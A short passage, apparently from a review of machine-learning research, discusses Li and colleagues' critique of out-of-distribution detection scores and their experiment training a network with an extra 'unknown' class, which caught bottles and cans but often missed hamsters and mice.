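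The critique shows that none of these scores can be reliable for every unknown class, which agrees with the theorems on learnability. It doesn't show that the scores are useless, and Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes because it generally improves detection. Their experiments also show that the features a detector needs depend on the unknown class, which makes it hard to accept without qualification their claim that detection is misdirected rather than inherently difficult.

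The most direct change is to train the network with an extra class for inputs outside the known classes. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups. It often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
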